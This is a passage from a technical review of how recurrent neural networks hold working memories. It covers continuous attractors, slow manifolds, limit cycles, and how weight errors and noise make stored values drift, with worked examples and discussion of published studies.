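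In the large experiment, networks with full-rank weights had to report, after a delay, which of two cues had appeared. Slow points were common at short delays and low learning rates, limit cycles replaced them as delays grew, and beyond some delay the networks learned nothing. The critical learning rate at this outer boundary fell as the delay to the power −2.40. This exponent lies between the −2 and −3 predicted for limit cycles, as expected if limit cycles are the last solution to fail. The experiment did not measure the steeper exponents for slow points, so the evidence for −4 and −5 comes only from the one-variable model. In 8,000 other networks trained to respond without a delay, the length of the response period had little effect on the critical learning rate.

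The result changed when training added a short period after the response in which the output had to return to zero. In the small networks, 30 milliseconds was enough to favour limit cycles, and in the large experiment the slow-point solutions disappeared. This is probably because a limit cycle leaves the response region by itself, while a state that comes to rest there keeps responding. The exponent also changed to −1.57, outside the predicted range.

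In the large experiment, Kurtkaya and colleagues counted any successful network as a slow-point network if its activity varied little after the trial. They did not search for slow points, so this count could include networks that rely on ordinary fixed points.

### Storing a value in the phase of a cycle

*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* proposes that a limit cycle can also store a continuous value in its phase, which is how far the state has travelled round the cycle. After a push off the cycle, the state returns to it, but a push along the cycle shifts the phase permanently. The phase is therefore a neutral direction, like position on a ring attractor, and the gradient along it neither vanishes nor explodes. Unlike a ring attractor, a limit cycle persists under small changes in the weights.

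The value is hard to read because the phase changes all the time. The shift is visible only in comparison with an identical oscillator that did not receive the push. If the periods of the two oscillators differ by 0.1%, their phase difference drifts by a tenth of a cycle in 100 cycles. The oscillators therefore still need fine-tuning, now to match their periods. The proposed solution is that biology could set the periods through quantities that learning does not alter, such as the time a signal takes to travel along a nerve fibre.

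The study applies this idea, as a hypothesis, to the fly's sense of heading. Two oscillators have the same period. Clockwise turns shift the phase of one and anticlockwise turns shift the other, so the phase difference tracks the heading. Their signals travel around a ring of neurons and coincide at a place that depends on the phase difference. Averaged over a cycle, the activity there looks like a stationary bump, although the circuit has no ring attractor. The mechanism's robustness depends on the periods staying equal.

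The researchers also initialised plain networks and GRUs with pairs of units that oscillate. On two of the four tasks, copying a sequence after a delay and classifying images pixel by pixel, only these networks learned reliably. The oscillations had often disappeared by the end of training, which suggests that they helped to carry the learning signal but that the trained networks held the memory in some other way.

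### Memories that fade

A network can also hold a memory on a slow manifold that leads to a resting point unrelated to that memory. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units to add two digits, each either 0 or 1. Each digit arrived as a noisy two-dimensional signal, followed by a delay. Training adjusted only output weights that feed back into the network, as in Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network. During the delays, a two-number readout had to stay at a constant value representing the digit, but individual units could vary.

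To classify the networks, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped each trial at the end of the first delay and let the network keep running without input for ten times the length of a trial.

| What happened without input | Networks |
|---|---|
| The state stayed at a fixed point that represented the digit | 703 |
| The state moved to a fixed point unrelated to the digit | 534 |
| The state settled on a limit cycle | 182 |
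| Either of the last two, depending on the stimulus | 105 |

In an example from the second group, the Jacobian at the single resting point had many eigenvalues close to the neutral value. The state moved slowly towards that point, mainly in directions that did not affect the readout, and units switched on and off in turn while the readout stayed nearly constant. Judging the network by speed alone would therefore have underestimated its memory.

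Networks with a fixed point for each digit held their memory however long the delay became, while slow-manifold networks tolerated a delay twice as long as in training and then gradually lost it. But modest noise added to the first stimulus made the fixed-point networks fail, while the slow-manifold networks coped with noise as large as the stimulus. Noise could push a fixed-point network towards the wrong digit, and the attractor then preserved the mistake. The slow-manifold networks had no competing attractor to capture the state.

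This advantage does not show that a continuous memory would resist noise, because the networks stored one of two digits, so small displacements did not matter, and the noise was in the stimulus instead of the network's activity during the delay. Strong starting feedback weights favoured fixed points, and weak ones favoured slow manifolds and limit cycles.

### Adding two numbers across a delay

A ghost is poorly suited to storing a continuous value because it slows the state only in a narrow region. Even with r = 0 in dx/dt = x² + r, a state that starts at 0.01 reaches infinity after 100 time units, and one that starts at 0.001 moves 11% further out in that time. To store any value in a wide range, a network's state must move slowly throughout that range.

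The delayed addition task requires a network to hold a sum through a delay. At every step the network receives a random number between 0 and 1, and a second input marks two of the numbers. At the end of the trial it has to output the sum of the marked numbers. In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025), Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues used trials of 40 steps in which the second marked number came before the halfway point, so the network had to hold the sum for at least 20 steps.

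Accuracy stayed low for a long time, then rose suddenly. Searches for slow points at different stages of training showed that their arrangement changed just before the jump. In one network, a new arm of slow points appeared around epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and caused only a brief spike in the loss. By epoch 2,500 the slow points formed roughly a plane, and accuracy improved.

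Rank-one networks made the change easier to interpret because a single variable, κ, held the stored value. Of 100 such networks, 97 learned the task by forming a flat stretch from 0 to 2, the full range of possible sums, on which κ hardly moved. The length of this stretch grew with accuracy, but the number of fixed points was not clearly related to accuracy. At the end of training, at least half of the networks had only one fixed point between −3 and 3, and about a fifth had never gone through a bifurcation. If the single fixed point is stable, every stored sum eventually drifts towards it, as on a leaky line, but the trial ends before the drift matters.

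### Penalties that favour slow activity

Researchers can encourage such flat regions by adding a penalty to the training error. Schmidt and colleagues proposed one in 2021, which Haputhanthri and colleagues describe and re-ran. It applies to networks with the update

x(t+1) = A x(t) + W max(0, x(t)) + C s(t) + h,

where s is the input, C holds the input weights and the diagonal matrix A sets how much of its own value each unit keeps. For a chosen group of memory units, the penalty is

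λ [Σ (Aᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σ Wᵢⱼ² + Σ hᵢ²],

where the middle sum runs over the connections from other units. If the penalty is zero, each memory unit follows xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + input. This is the one-unit memory with a weight of exactly 1 and no background input, and several such units together form a plane attractor or one of higher dimension.

In this task, though, the penalty must not reach zero, because the memory units would then receive nothing from the rest of the network and would add up every number in the stream, including the unmarked ones. Storing only the marked numbers requires small connections from other units, which a penalty of finite strength allows.

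The long plateau before learning almost disappeared when the researchers applied the penalty to half of the 40 units, and it disappeared when they built the attractor into the starting weights. In networks with both the penalty and the built-in attractor, a linear readout could recover both marked numbers from the memory units throughout a 60-step trial, but not from the other units or from ordinary networks. The designer must know which attractor the task needs, and the method works only for networks whose equations have this form.

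Haputhanthri and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty on the activity instead of the weights, called temporal consistency regularisation. It adds up the squared change in each memory unit from one step to the next:

(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ (xᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t−1))².

The penalty shortened the plateau on delayed addition, and more so at higher strengths, but it was generally slower than Schmidt and colleagues' penalty. It also sped up LSTMs on the same task. It helped most clearly on a different task, deciding which of two inputs had delivered more pulses, in networks that started with very strong random connections. With the penalty, 14 of 20 such networks learned within 30,000 epochs, compared with none of 20 without it. The gain was small in networks with ordinary starting weights, and a strong penalty often slowed further learning after the slow points had formed.

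The penalty does little to prevent slow drift. A unit that moves by 0.01 at each of 40 steps ends up 0.4 from its starting value, but its squared changes add up to only 0.004. A single jump of 0.4, which a unit might need to store a new number, adds 0.16. The penalty also does not specify the shape of the memory. When Haputhanthri and colleagues used the penalty alone as a learning rule, briefly after each of 25 cues, the network formed 25 stable fixed points, one for each cue.

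## What small weight errors and noise do to a line or a ring

Trained networks only approximate continuous attractors, so their stored values drift. Two systems small enough to solve by hand show how the drift depends on the size of the weight error and what noise adds to it.

### Two units with slightly wrong weights

The line attractor in the first section had two units that inhibit each other with weight −1, while each receives a constant input of 1:

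dx/dt = −x + [Wx + b]₊, with off-diagonal weights of −1 and b = (1, 1).

The difference x₁ − x₂ holds the stored value, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the off-diagonal weights are −w instead, then as long as both units are active,

d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = 2 − (1 + w)(x₁ + x₂)

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(1 − w)(x₁ − x₂).

| Off-diagonal weights | Eigenvalue along the line | Eigenvalue off the line | Stored value |
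|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | −0.01 | −1.99 | Decays to 0 with a time constant of 100 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | Stays where it is |
| −1.01 | +0.01 | −2.01 | Grows until one unit is silent |

At −0.99 the only fixed point is the middle of the line, where both units are equally active. A stored value of 0.8 falls to 0.29 in 100 time units. At −1.01 the middle point is a saddle, and values move away from it to the two ends. A value of 0.1 takes about 230 time units to reach an end, after which the network stores only its sign. With either error, the sum still settles within a few time units, so the state converges quickly to a line only about 0.004 from the original.

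An error in the constant inputs instead makes the state drift at the same speed everywhere on the line. With inputs of 1.01 and 0.99, the difference grows by 0.02 per time unit, so the state crosses the whole line in 100 time units. In Seung's comparison, this error tilts the trough slightly, and *Basic mechanisms for graded persistent activity* (Brody, Romo and Kepecs, 2003) describes the result as a steady drift down the slope.

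Ságodi and colleagues analyzed random errors in all four weights, including each unit's weight onto itself, which should be zero. The line collapses to a single stable point with probability ¾, and breaks into two stable points with a saddle between them with probability ¼. The state in which only one unit is active is stable if the error in that unit's weight onto itself is larger than the error in its weight onto the other unit. For small independent errors, this is true of both units a quarter of the time, which gives two stable ends. It is true of exactly one unit half the time, and every value then slides to that unit's end. It is true of neither unit the remaining quarter of the time, and the values converge on a point in between. The line survives intact only if each unit's two outgoing weights have exactly the same error, which has probability zero.

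### What survives a small change

The slow line that remains in these examples is an instance of the persistent manifold theorem, which the mathematician Neil Fenichel published in 1971. Ságodi and colleagues apply it to a network with an exact continuous attractor and a small change to its dynamics:

dx/dt = f(x) + ε p(x),

where the largest value of |p(x)| is 1, so ε is the size of the change. Let y be the position along the attractor and z the displacement off it. The equations then take the form

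dy/dt = ε g(y, z, ε) and dz/dt = h(y, z, ε).

If ε is 0, y never changes. The theorem has three conditions:

- The dynamics are smooth, and the change is small both in size and in slope.
- The attractor is in one piece, has a finite extent and includes its own edges.
- The attractor is normally hyperbolic. This means that the only neutral eigenvalues belong to directions along it, and that all the others have real parts at least some fixed distance from zero everywhere on it. For an attractor, those real parts are negative.

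If ε is small enough, the changed network still has a slow manifold, at a distance from the original that is at most proportional to ε. A line or ring may bend or stretch, but it remains a line or ring. The manifold still attracts nearby states, and a state on it stays on it unless it leaves through an edge, if there is one. The fixed points no longer form a continuum, because the state now moves at a speed of about ε|g| wherever g is not zero.

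The third condition excludes some constructions that look like continuous attractors. Ságodi and colleagues built rings in networks of ten units by prescribing three fixed points and the eigenvalues at those points. The state returned to the ring after pushes of size 0.01 within the plane of the ring, but typically moved away after pushes of only 0.00001 out of that plane.

The two-unit example does not meet the first condition, because [·]₊ has a corner at zero. For such networks the theorem also requires the manifold to attract states from everywhere, which the two-unit line does. The basic theorem does not cover an unbounded plane either. More general versions exist, but Ságodi and colleagues argue that neural activity is bounded anyway.

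They checked the prediction on several published models of ring attractors. In one, a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, the fixed points form a hexagon. When they added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights, the continuum collapsed to between 2 and 12 separate fixed points, but the hexagonal loop joining them remained. Over a range of error sizes, the number of fixed points depended on the pattern of the errors, not their size. A larger error of the same pattern therefore leaves the same resting points and makes the state reach them sooner.

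### Speed as a measure of distance

The theorem starts from an exact attractor, which no trained network has, so Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a slow manifold meets the same conditions and attracts nearby states, some small change to the velocities turns the manifold into an exact continuous attractor. This change is nowhere larger than the greatest speed along the manifold. They construct it by subtracting the velocity at each point on the manifold and letting the correction fade out smoothly with distance. The greatest speed therefore limits how far the network is from one with a perfect memory. In the two-unit network with weights of −0.99, this speed is about 0.007.

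The converse requires a change in velocities, and a particular network may have no setting of its weights that produces it. An extended version counts only the part of the speed that changes the output, which suits networks like those of Ghazizadeh and Ching, whose unit activity kept changing while the readout stayed steady.

Greatest speed also limits the error. If φ is the velocity along the manifold, then

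average distance moved after time t ≤ t × (greatest value of |φ|).

A state that never moves faster than η cannot move further than ηt in time t. For the two-unit network with weights of −0.99, the stored value changes by at most 0.01 per time unit, so the bound on the error is 0.1 after 10 time units and 1 after 100. The actual average errors, for values spread evenly between −1 and 1, are 0.05 and 0.32. The bound is informative only about short times, because it is about the same for weights of −1.01, even though that network keeps the sign of the value forever and the −0.99 network eventually loses the value completely.

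### A ring with eight resting points

In the long run, the memory depends on where the drift stops. On a ring the possibilities are limited. Let the velocity at angle θ be v(θ). If v is never zero, the state goes round forever, and the ring has become a limit cycle. If v changes sign, it must do so an even number of times on the way round, alternately from positive to negative and back. The ring then contains equal numbers of stable points and saddles in alternation. (The velocity could also touch zero without changing sign, but almost any further change in the weights removes such a point.)

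A ring with eight stable points illustrates the difference between short and long times:

dθ/dt = −0.001 sin(8θ) radians per step.

This is the ring from the discussion of slow-point thresholds, drifting ten times faster. It has stable points every 45 degrees and saddles halfway between them. The equation has an exact solution: for an angle θ measured from the nearest stable point,

tan(4θ(t)) = tan(4θ(0)) e^(−0.008t).

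| Steps | Bound (degrees) | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 14.7 | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 57.3 | 11.2 | 22.0 |
| No limit | None | 11.25 | 22.5 |

For the first 100 steps, the bound is almost exact for the angles that drift fastest. After 393 steps it exceeds 22.5 degrees and is no longer useful, because no angle can cross a saddle, so none can drift more than the 22.5 degrees between a saddle and a stable point. Eventually the state retains only which of the eight stable points it reached, or three bits. A ring with the same greatest speed but only four stable points would have the same bound at 256 steps, but its eventual errors would be twice as large. On a limit cycle the error can reach 180 degrees.

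Networks with very different resting points can have the same maximum speed, so we can infer little about what a network will remember later from its performance during a task. The networks that Ságodi and colleagues trained to remember an angle stayed within the bound for the length of their task.

### Noise accumulates along the manifold

Noise adds random movement to the predictable changes in the stored value described so far. Suppose each unit of the exact two-unit line attractor receives independent noise with variance σ² per unit of time. The sum x₁ + x₂ is pulled back to 1 at a rate of 2, so its variance levels off at σ²/2. The difference x₁ − x₂ has no restoring force, so noise accumulates in it and its variance grows as 2σ²t. With σ = 0.01, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.007, while the difference has one of 0.14 after 100 time units, about 20 times as large.

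The same thing happens on any continuous attractor. Fast decay removes the noise in the directions that lead off the manifold, and the noise along it adds up to a random walk, or diffusion, with variance

σ²(t) = 2Dt.

The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly the memory loses precision. The typical error grows with the square root of time, so a delay four times as long doubles it. On a ring, the error stops growing once the angle is completely random, with a standard deviation of 104 degrees.

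For networks of neurons that fire at random moments, Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, derived the coefficient from the network itself:

2D = Σᵢ vᵢ² rᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the average firing rate of neuron i, and v is the left eigenvector for the neutral direction, which determines how much of a push the network retains. Its entry vᵢ is therefore the distance that one spike from neuron i eventually moves the state along the manifold. The formula adds up the variances of these small, independent steps.

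Larger networks hold a memory more accurately because, when N neurons share it, a spike from any one of them moves the state by an amount proportional to 1/N. Each neuron then contributes variance proportional to 1/N², so the diffusion coefficient D, which sums over all N neurons, is proportional to 1/N. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the typical error, but Brody and colleagues point out that averaging over neurons never reduces the random walk to zero. Slower synapses also reduce D. Doubling the synaptic time constant τ divides D by four if the firing rates and the shape of the activity stay the same. These results assume that neurons spike independently, because noise that many neurons share does not average out.

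Burak and Fiete also found a lower limit on D. Let J be the rate at which an ideal observer of the spikes gains information about the state, so that the variance of the observer's best estimate after a short time Δt is 1/(JΔt). Then

2DJ ≥ 1/τ².

The network uses its own spikes to maintain its state, so it cannot hold the state more precisely than those spikes encode it. Fiete gives this intuition in *Of noise and neurons*, an interview with Dambrot (2012) that also shows simulations of a ring of 1,024 neurons agreeing with the theory. A network with symmetric connections reaches the limit only if its neurons' firing rates rise exponentially with their input. Another consequence is that an observer gains almost nothing by counting spikes for longer than τ, because the state moves in the meantime.

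Noise can also cause systematic drift if D varies along the manifold. The displacement from this drift is proportional to t/N, while the displacement from diffusion is proportional to √(t/N), so in a large network diffusion has the larger effect for a long time. Adjusting the weights can cancel the drift but not the diffusion.

Artificial networks usually run without noise, so the same inputs produce the same states every time. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the hidden state during training, which favours solutions with fast attraction to the manifold.

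### Shallow wells

A weight error that breaks a ring into separate stable points also counteracts diffusion, because each stable point pulls the state back after small random pushes. Kilpatrick, Ermentrout and Doiron (2013), in *Optimizing working memory with heterogeneity of recurrent cortical excitation*, studied this trade-off with the equation

dθ = −h sin(nθ) dt + σ dW,

which is the drifting ring above plus noise. The ring has n wells, each a stable point with the stretch of ring that drains into it. Over long times the state hops from well to well, and these hops amount to slower diffusion:

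D_eff = (σ²/2) / I₀(2h/(nσ²))².

The function I₀, a modified Bessel function, equals 1 at zero and grows almost exponentially. (The printed formula lacks the square, but the integral from which Kilpatrick and colleagues derive it requires one.)

For the ring with h = 0.001 and n = 8, let each step add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees. The argument of I₀ is 2.5, and the wells reduce long-run diffusion by a factor of 11. The state hops to a neighbouring well about once in 67,000 steps. The price is that each angle first moves towards the centre of its well. Taking both effects together, the typical error (root mean square) compares with that of a perfectly flat ring as follows:

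| Delay in steps | Flat ring (degrees) | Ring with eight wells (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | About 16 |
| 10,000 | 57 | About 23 |

For delays much shorter than this, the flat ring is more accurate, because the pull of the wells adds an error before it has had time to limit the noise. With 16 wells and the same h, each well is shallower, and diffusion falls by a factor of only 2. One well is the worst case for a stored value. The two-unit network with weights of −0.99 has one well, and it limits the noise in the difference by pulling every value to zero.

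Kilpatrick and colleagues simulated a ring of 256 excitatory and 64 inhibitory spiking neurons, and varied the strength of the excitatory connections by 2.5% in a regular pattern around the ring. This created wells that slowed the wandering of the activity bump. An intermediate number of wells preserved the most information about the original stimulus over the delay, because the state hops between wells when there are too many, and with too few it can't represent the stimuli separately. For long delays, the best number is smaller than the number of possible stimuli.

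Brody and colleagues argue more generally that the most robust way to store a continuous value is to approximate it with many closely spaced discrete states, as digital computers do. They cite a model made of many units, each with two stable states, that keeps working when its connection strengths change by up to 16%, whereas a 1% change is too much for a line-attractor model of the eye integrator.

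Accidental weight errors produce unevenly spaced wells. In *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of continuous attractors* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2018), random long-range connections turn the flat ring or line into a rugged landscape. While an external signal drives the bump across it quickly enough, the ruggedness acts like additional noise. Once the bump stops, it can get stuck. *Stability of working memory in continuous attractor networks* reduces a complete ring network to a single equation with one term for drift and one for diffusion, so one can compare the two directly.

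### How small is small enough

Memming, a co-author of the study by Ságodi and colleagues, writes in *Bringing back Continuous Attractors* that these networks are "much less fragile than once thought". But the theorem holds only for "sufficiently small" changes and gives no bound on their size, so it may or may not apply to a brain whose synapses vary by 10%, or to a trained network at an unknown distance from an exact attractor.

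Some changes to a network are too large for its ring to survive. Ságodi and colleagues simulated networks with rank-two weights that would form an exact ring attractor if they had infinitely many units. They treat a finite network as a small change to the infinite one. Finite networks still had a ring, with a few stable points or a limit cycle on it, but in very small networks the ring disappeared, and only the plane that had contained it remained as a slow manifold. The theorem does not predict the size at which this happens.

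A network can satisfy the theorem and still have no useful memory. If the weights in the two-unit example are −0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, and the state still approaches a line before moving along it, but the time constant along the line is only 2. A useful criterion therefore has to come from the task. If an angle must stay within 5 degrees for 256 steps, it is enough that no state on the ring moves faster than 0.00034 radians per step. This criterion does not depend on ε, because the error bound holds for drift of any size. The theorem explains why one should expect a slow manifold near an exact attractor, but one has to measure the speed to know whether a particular manifold is slow enough.

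The drift speed is harder to predict from the size of the weight errors, because it also depends on how the errors are arranged. Consider a large ring network of N units in which each unit adds up many small inputs. If every weight has its own independent error, the errors average out over both the inputs to each unit and the units that hold the memory, so the drift speed is roughly proportional to 1/N. If all the outgoing weights of a unit share one error, every receiving unit gets the same set of errors, so they average out only over the inputs and the speed is roughly proportional to 1/√N. A uniform error in every weight causes no drift on a symmetric ring, but it causes drift on a line regardless of the number of units. The same percentage error can therefore be harmless in one network and ruin the memory in another, and small networks are the most vulnerable. Experiments that change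 the weights by 1% in networks built on the fly's compass wiring measure the damage directly.

The requirements are also looser while the network receives input about the value it represents. Kühn and Monasson (2024), in *Information content in continuous attractor neural networks is preserved*, calculated how much information a network's activity carries about a position when its connections include a random component. When this disorder is weak, the information lost grows less than proportionally with its strength, and the loss remains small up to moderate strengths. But their network receives a signal about the position throughout, which prevents the drift that would accumulate during a delay, so the result does not show that a memory would survive the same disorder.

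## Networks trained to remember an angle

Fenichel's theorem describes what remains of an exact continuous attractor after a small change to its dynamics. Training doesn't start from an exact attractor, so only experiments can show whether a trained network ends up near one. Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to store an angle and measured how fast the angle drifts at points all around the ring. Earlier studies had found rings in trained networks but had not measured the drift.

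### Rings in earlier networks

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, trained a network of 100 units to track a heading. The network received the starting heading and then a turning speed every 25 milliseconds for 500 steps, or 12.5 seconds. Its two outputs had to give the sine and cosine of the current heading.

The connections started out random, but after training most units had taken on the roles that Skaggs and colleagues had designed by hand. Some, called compass units, responded only to heading. They excited units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Others, called shifters, responded to both heading and turning direction, and excited compass units whose preferred headings were slightly further in that direction.

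The researchers then cut the shifters' output connections while the network was holding a fixed heading. Without the clockwise shifters, the stored heading rotated anticlockwise, and without the anticlockwise shifters it rotated clockwise. The two groups therefore drive the heading in opposite directions even at rest, and it stays still only if their effects cancel. With both groups disconnected, the compass units still held the heading.

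To look for an attractor, Cueva and colleagues ran the network on 180 sequences with a starting heading and no turning. The activity quickly settled onto a closed loop, and two principal components captured 91% of its variance. The plot shows that the network kept the headings apart, but it does not show how far each one moved along the loop.

In a second study, *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to remember the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. After the first line, the activity formed a ring, with 92% of its variance in two components. After the second, it took four components to capture 93%. The two orientations lay on circles in nearly perpendicular planes, and the circles together formed a Clifford torus. On an ordinary doughnut surface, the circles for one angle change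 size with the other angle, so the network would store the two orientations unequally. Persistent homology cannot distinguish a Clifford torus from a doughnut surface because they have the same holes.

Noise during training also changed what these networks learned. In one version, the network also had to report whether the second line was clockwise of the first. It exaggerated the difference between lines at 50 and 53 degrees, as people do, but only if it had been trained with noise in its activity. The yes-or-no answer is easier to preserve under noise than the exact angles, and the network used it to constrain its estimates of the angles.

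A ring in a plot, like a line, is weak evidence of an attractor. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, proved that if the possible inputs form an m-dimensional set, the states that a network reaches from a fixed starting state form a set of at most m + 1 dimensions, the extra one being time. If the only input is a cued angle, m is 1, and at any one moment the states for all possible angles form a closed curve. This is true even of an untrained network, although its curve usually shrinks to a point once the cue ends. The evidence for a memory is that the curve does not shrink to a point and the angles stay spread out along it. A ring is more informative in a network that integrates turning speeds, because these can vary over time in unlimited ways and the theorem therefore does not limit the network's states to a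 few dimensions.

### Two tasks and nine kinds of network

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks. In angular velocity integration, the network receives a smoothly varying random turning speed for 256 steps and must output the sine and cosine of the current angle. A trained linear map converts the starting angle into the initial hidden state. In the memory-guided saccade task (a saccade is a quick eye movement), the network receives a direction, remembers it through a delay of 50 to 400 steps without input, and reports it after a cue. A trial lasts 512 steps, and the first five steps after the cue do not count towards the error. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* later used versions of both tasks to compare network designs.

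The networks follow the update rule

x(t) = f(W x(t−1) + W_in I(t) + b) + noise,

where I is the input. The output is a linear function of x. The researchers tried three functions for f (ReLU, tanh, and tanh with negative values set to zero) and three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units). They trained ten networks for each of the nine combinations, with 5,000 weight updates and 64 new trials per update.

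Some networks did not learn the task, so the analysis includes only those with a normalised mean squared error below −20 decibels, which is 1% of the average squared size of the target. For a target on a circle of radius 1, this threshold corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1 from the correct point, or about 6 degrees if the whole error is in the angle.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every unit at every step. It constantly pushes the state off any ring, so a network can do well only if its state returns. Ságodi and colleagues argue that a memory system must lie near a continuous attractor if it meets four conditions: its states correspond smoothly and almost one-to-one to the stored values, the stored value drifts slowly, and the memory tolerates both noise in the activity and small changes in the dynamics. They rely on noisy training to satisfy the last two. They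 trained all the networks with noise, so the experiment does not show whether networks trained without it would also form attracting rings.

### Tracing the ring from trajectories

The method does not minimise the speed q. It has five steps.

1. Start 1,024 trajectories with inputs from the task, then let the states evolve without noise for 16 times the length of the task. For angular velocity integration this is 4,096 steps.
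2. Keep the parts of each trajectory where the speed is below a thousandth of that trajectory's highest speed.
3. From these slow states, choose those whose outputs lie closest to points on the target circle, and fit a smooth closed curve (a periodic cubic spline) through them.
4. At 1,024 points along the curve, compute which way the output angle is moving. There is a fixed point wherever the direction reverses. It is stable if the flow on both sides points towards it, and a saddle if the flow points away.
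5. Compute the Jacobian at points on the curve and compare its two largest eigenvalues. If the curve is a slow manifold that attracts nearby states, the largest is much closer to zero than the second.

Simulated states follow the paths between fixed points, which a strict search for slow points can miss.

Step 3 always produces a closed curve, so the curve alone is not evidence that the network has a ring. Better evidence is that the flow runs along the curve and that long simulations end at the stable points found in step 4, which Ságodi and colleagues confirmed. Near the saddles, the flow sometimes seemed to point off the curve. They attribute this to numerical error, which is plausible because states move away from saddles, leaving few samples there. For one network, with 256 tanh units, the fitted curve was wrong.

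The speed limit in step 2 is also relative. If a trajectory's fastest step covers a distance of 1, the method accepts speeds up to 0.001 per step, and a state moving that fast covers 0.26 in 256 steps. A state within the limit can therefore still move too fast for the task. Step 4 measures the actual speed along the ring. It samples the ring every 0.35 degrees on average, so it can miss a stable point and a saddle that lie closer together than that.

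### What training produced

Ságodi and colleagues report that every solution had a slow manifold of the same shape as the stored quantity. The most common manifold was a ring on which stable points and saddles alternate. In the two networks whose eigenvalues they plot, the largest eigenvalue was not zero, so the ring was not an exact continuous attractor. There was still a clear gap between the largest eigenvalue and the second.

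A less common solution, found for example in a network trained on the saccade task, was a slow torus. A ring in this network repels nearby states, which settle on a doughnut-shaped surface around it. The state's position the long way round the doughnut represents the angle, while the state keeps circling the short way round. In the long run it settles on one of several stable limit cycles, each representing a different range of angles. The network therefore stores an angle in much the same way as a ring with separate stable points, except that its activity never comes to rest.

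The number of fixed points varied widely between networks, so networks are hard to compare by matching their fixed points one by one, even when they perform equally well. The shape of the slow manifold is more useful to compare because it was the same in each case. LSTMs and GRUs trained on the same task also had slow rings with varying numbers of fixed points.

The researchers also trained networks to integrate two turning speeds at once. These networks formed a slow torus of a different kind, with one direction for each angle. For these networks, the researchers counted a state as fixed once it changed by less than 10⁻⁴ between iterations, and treated states within 10⁻² of each other as the same point. A state moving just under 10⁻⁴ per step would cover about 0.026 in 256 steps, so some of these fixed points may only be slow points.

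### Error during the training time

To test the memory alone, Ságodi and colleagues placed the state on the ring, gave no input and measured how far the output angle had moved after 256 steps. The average error was small in most networks and stayed below the predicted bound, which is 256 times the greatest speed of the output angle. (For an error averaged over the whole trial, the bound is half as large.)

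The bound must hold if the fitted curve is correct, so the agreement is mainly evidence that the method found the right curve and measured the speed correctly. The useful result is that the speeds were low enough to keep the bound small in networks that did the task well.

These simulations contain no noise, so the error includes only drift, not diffusion, which *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026) treats as a separate way for a memory to fail. Suppose the ring is a circle of radius 10 in activity space, and only the component of the noise along the circle changes the angle. Noise of 0.1 per unit per step would then add a typical error of 0.1 × √256 / 10 = 0.16 radians, or about 9 degrees, over a 256-step trial. This added error would be smaller on a larger ring.

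The test also does not measure integration errors. If the greatest drift speed is 0.00022 radians per step, a steady turn slower than that cannot move the state past the points where the opposing drift is strongest, so the state gets stuck. Over 256 steps, the network could miss a turn of up to about 3 degrees.

### Error beyond the training time

If the delay is much longer than in training, the stored angle ends up at a stable point, as on the ring with eight resting points in the previous section. On a ring with N evenly spaced fixed points, counting both stable points and saddles, the final error averages 180/N degrees and is at most 360/N degrees.

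The measured errors are consistent with this. Networks with more fixed points had smaller errors, and the average error stayed below the average distance between neighbouring fixed points, which is 360/N degrees for N fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues call the relationship between error and N exponential, but the geometry implies that the long-run error is inversely proportional to N. Their appendix gives 360/N as an upper limit on the error, but this holds only if the fixed points are evenly spaced. If 16 fixed points are separated alternately by 10 and 35 degrees, the average final error is 14.7 degrees and the largest is 35, compared with 11.25 and 22.5 for even spacing.

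They also calculated a memory capacity, which is the entropy of the shares of the ring that flow to each stable point. Two stable points with equal shares keep one bit of information about the original angle. If one of them attracts 90% of the ring, only 0.47 bits remain.

Two networks with the same training loss can differ greatly on this measure. Consider two rings on which the angle drifts as

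dθ/dt = −v sin(nθ),

one with n = 2 stable points and v = 0.000214 radians per step, the other with n = 12 and v = 0.000220. Without noise, their average errors in degrees are:

| Steps without input | 2 stable points | 12 stable points |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 4,096 | 27 | 7.5 |
| No limit | 45 | 7.5 |

For the first 256 steps, most angles on both rings are still far from a stable point, so the error depends almost entirely on the speed of drift. The training loss covers only this period, so it favours slow drift but hardly depends on the number of stable points. That number is probably determined largely by the random starting weights and the course of training. After 4,096 steps, nearly every angle on the second ring has reached a stable point at most 15 degrees from where it started, while angles on the first ring are still drifting towards points up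 to 90 degrees away. Ságodi and colleagues plot the error over time for two of their trained networks that show a similar contrast.

Ranking these two rings by their eigenvalues would put them in the wrong order. At a stable point, the eigenvalue along the ring is −nv, which gives a time constant of about 2,300 steps for the ring with two stable points and about 380 for the ring with twelve. The ring with two therefore looks closer to a continuous attractor, but it loses more of the angle in the long run. A short test can't distinguish them either. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* reports errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees for its trained networks after 40 steps, and a network with almost any number of stable points could have errors that small.

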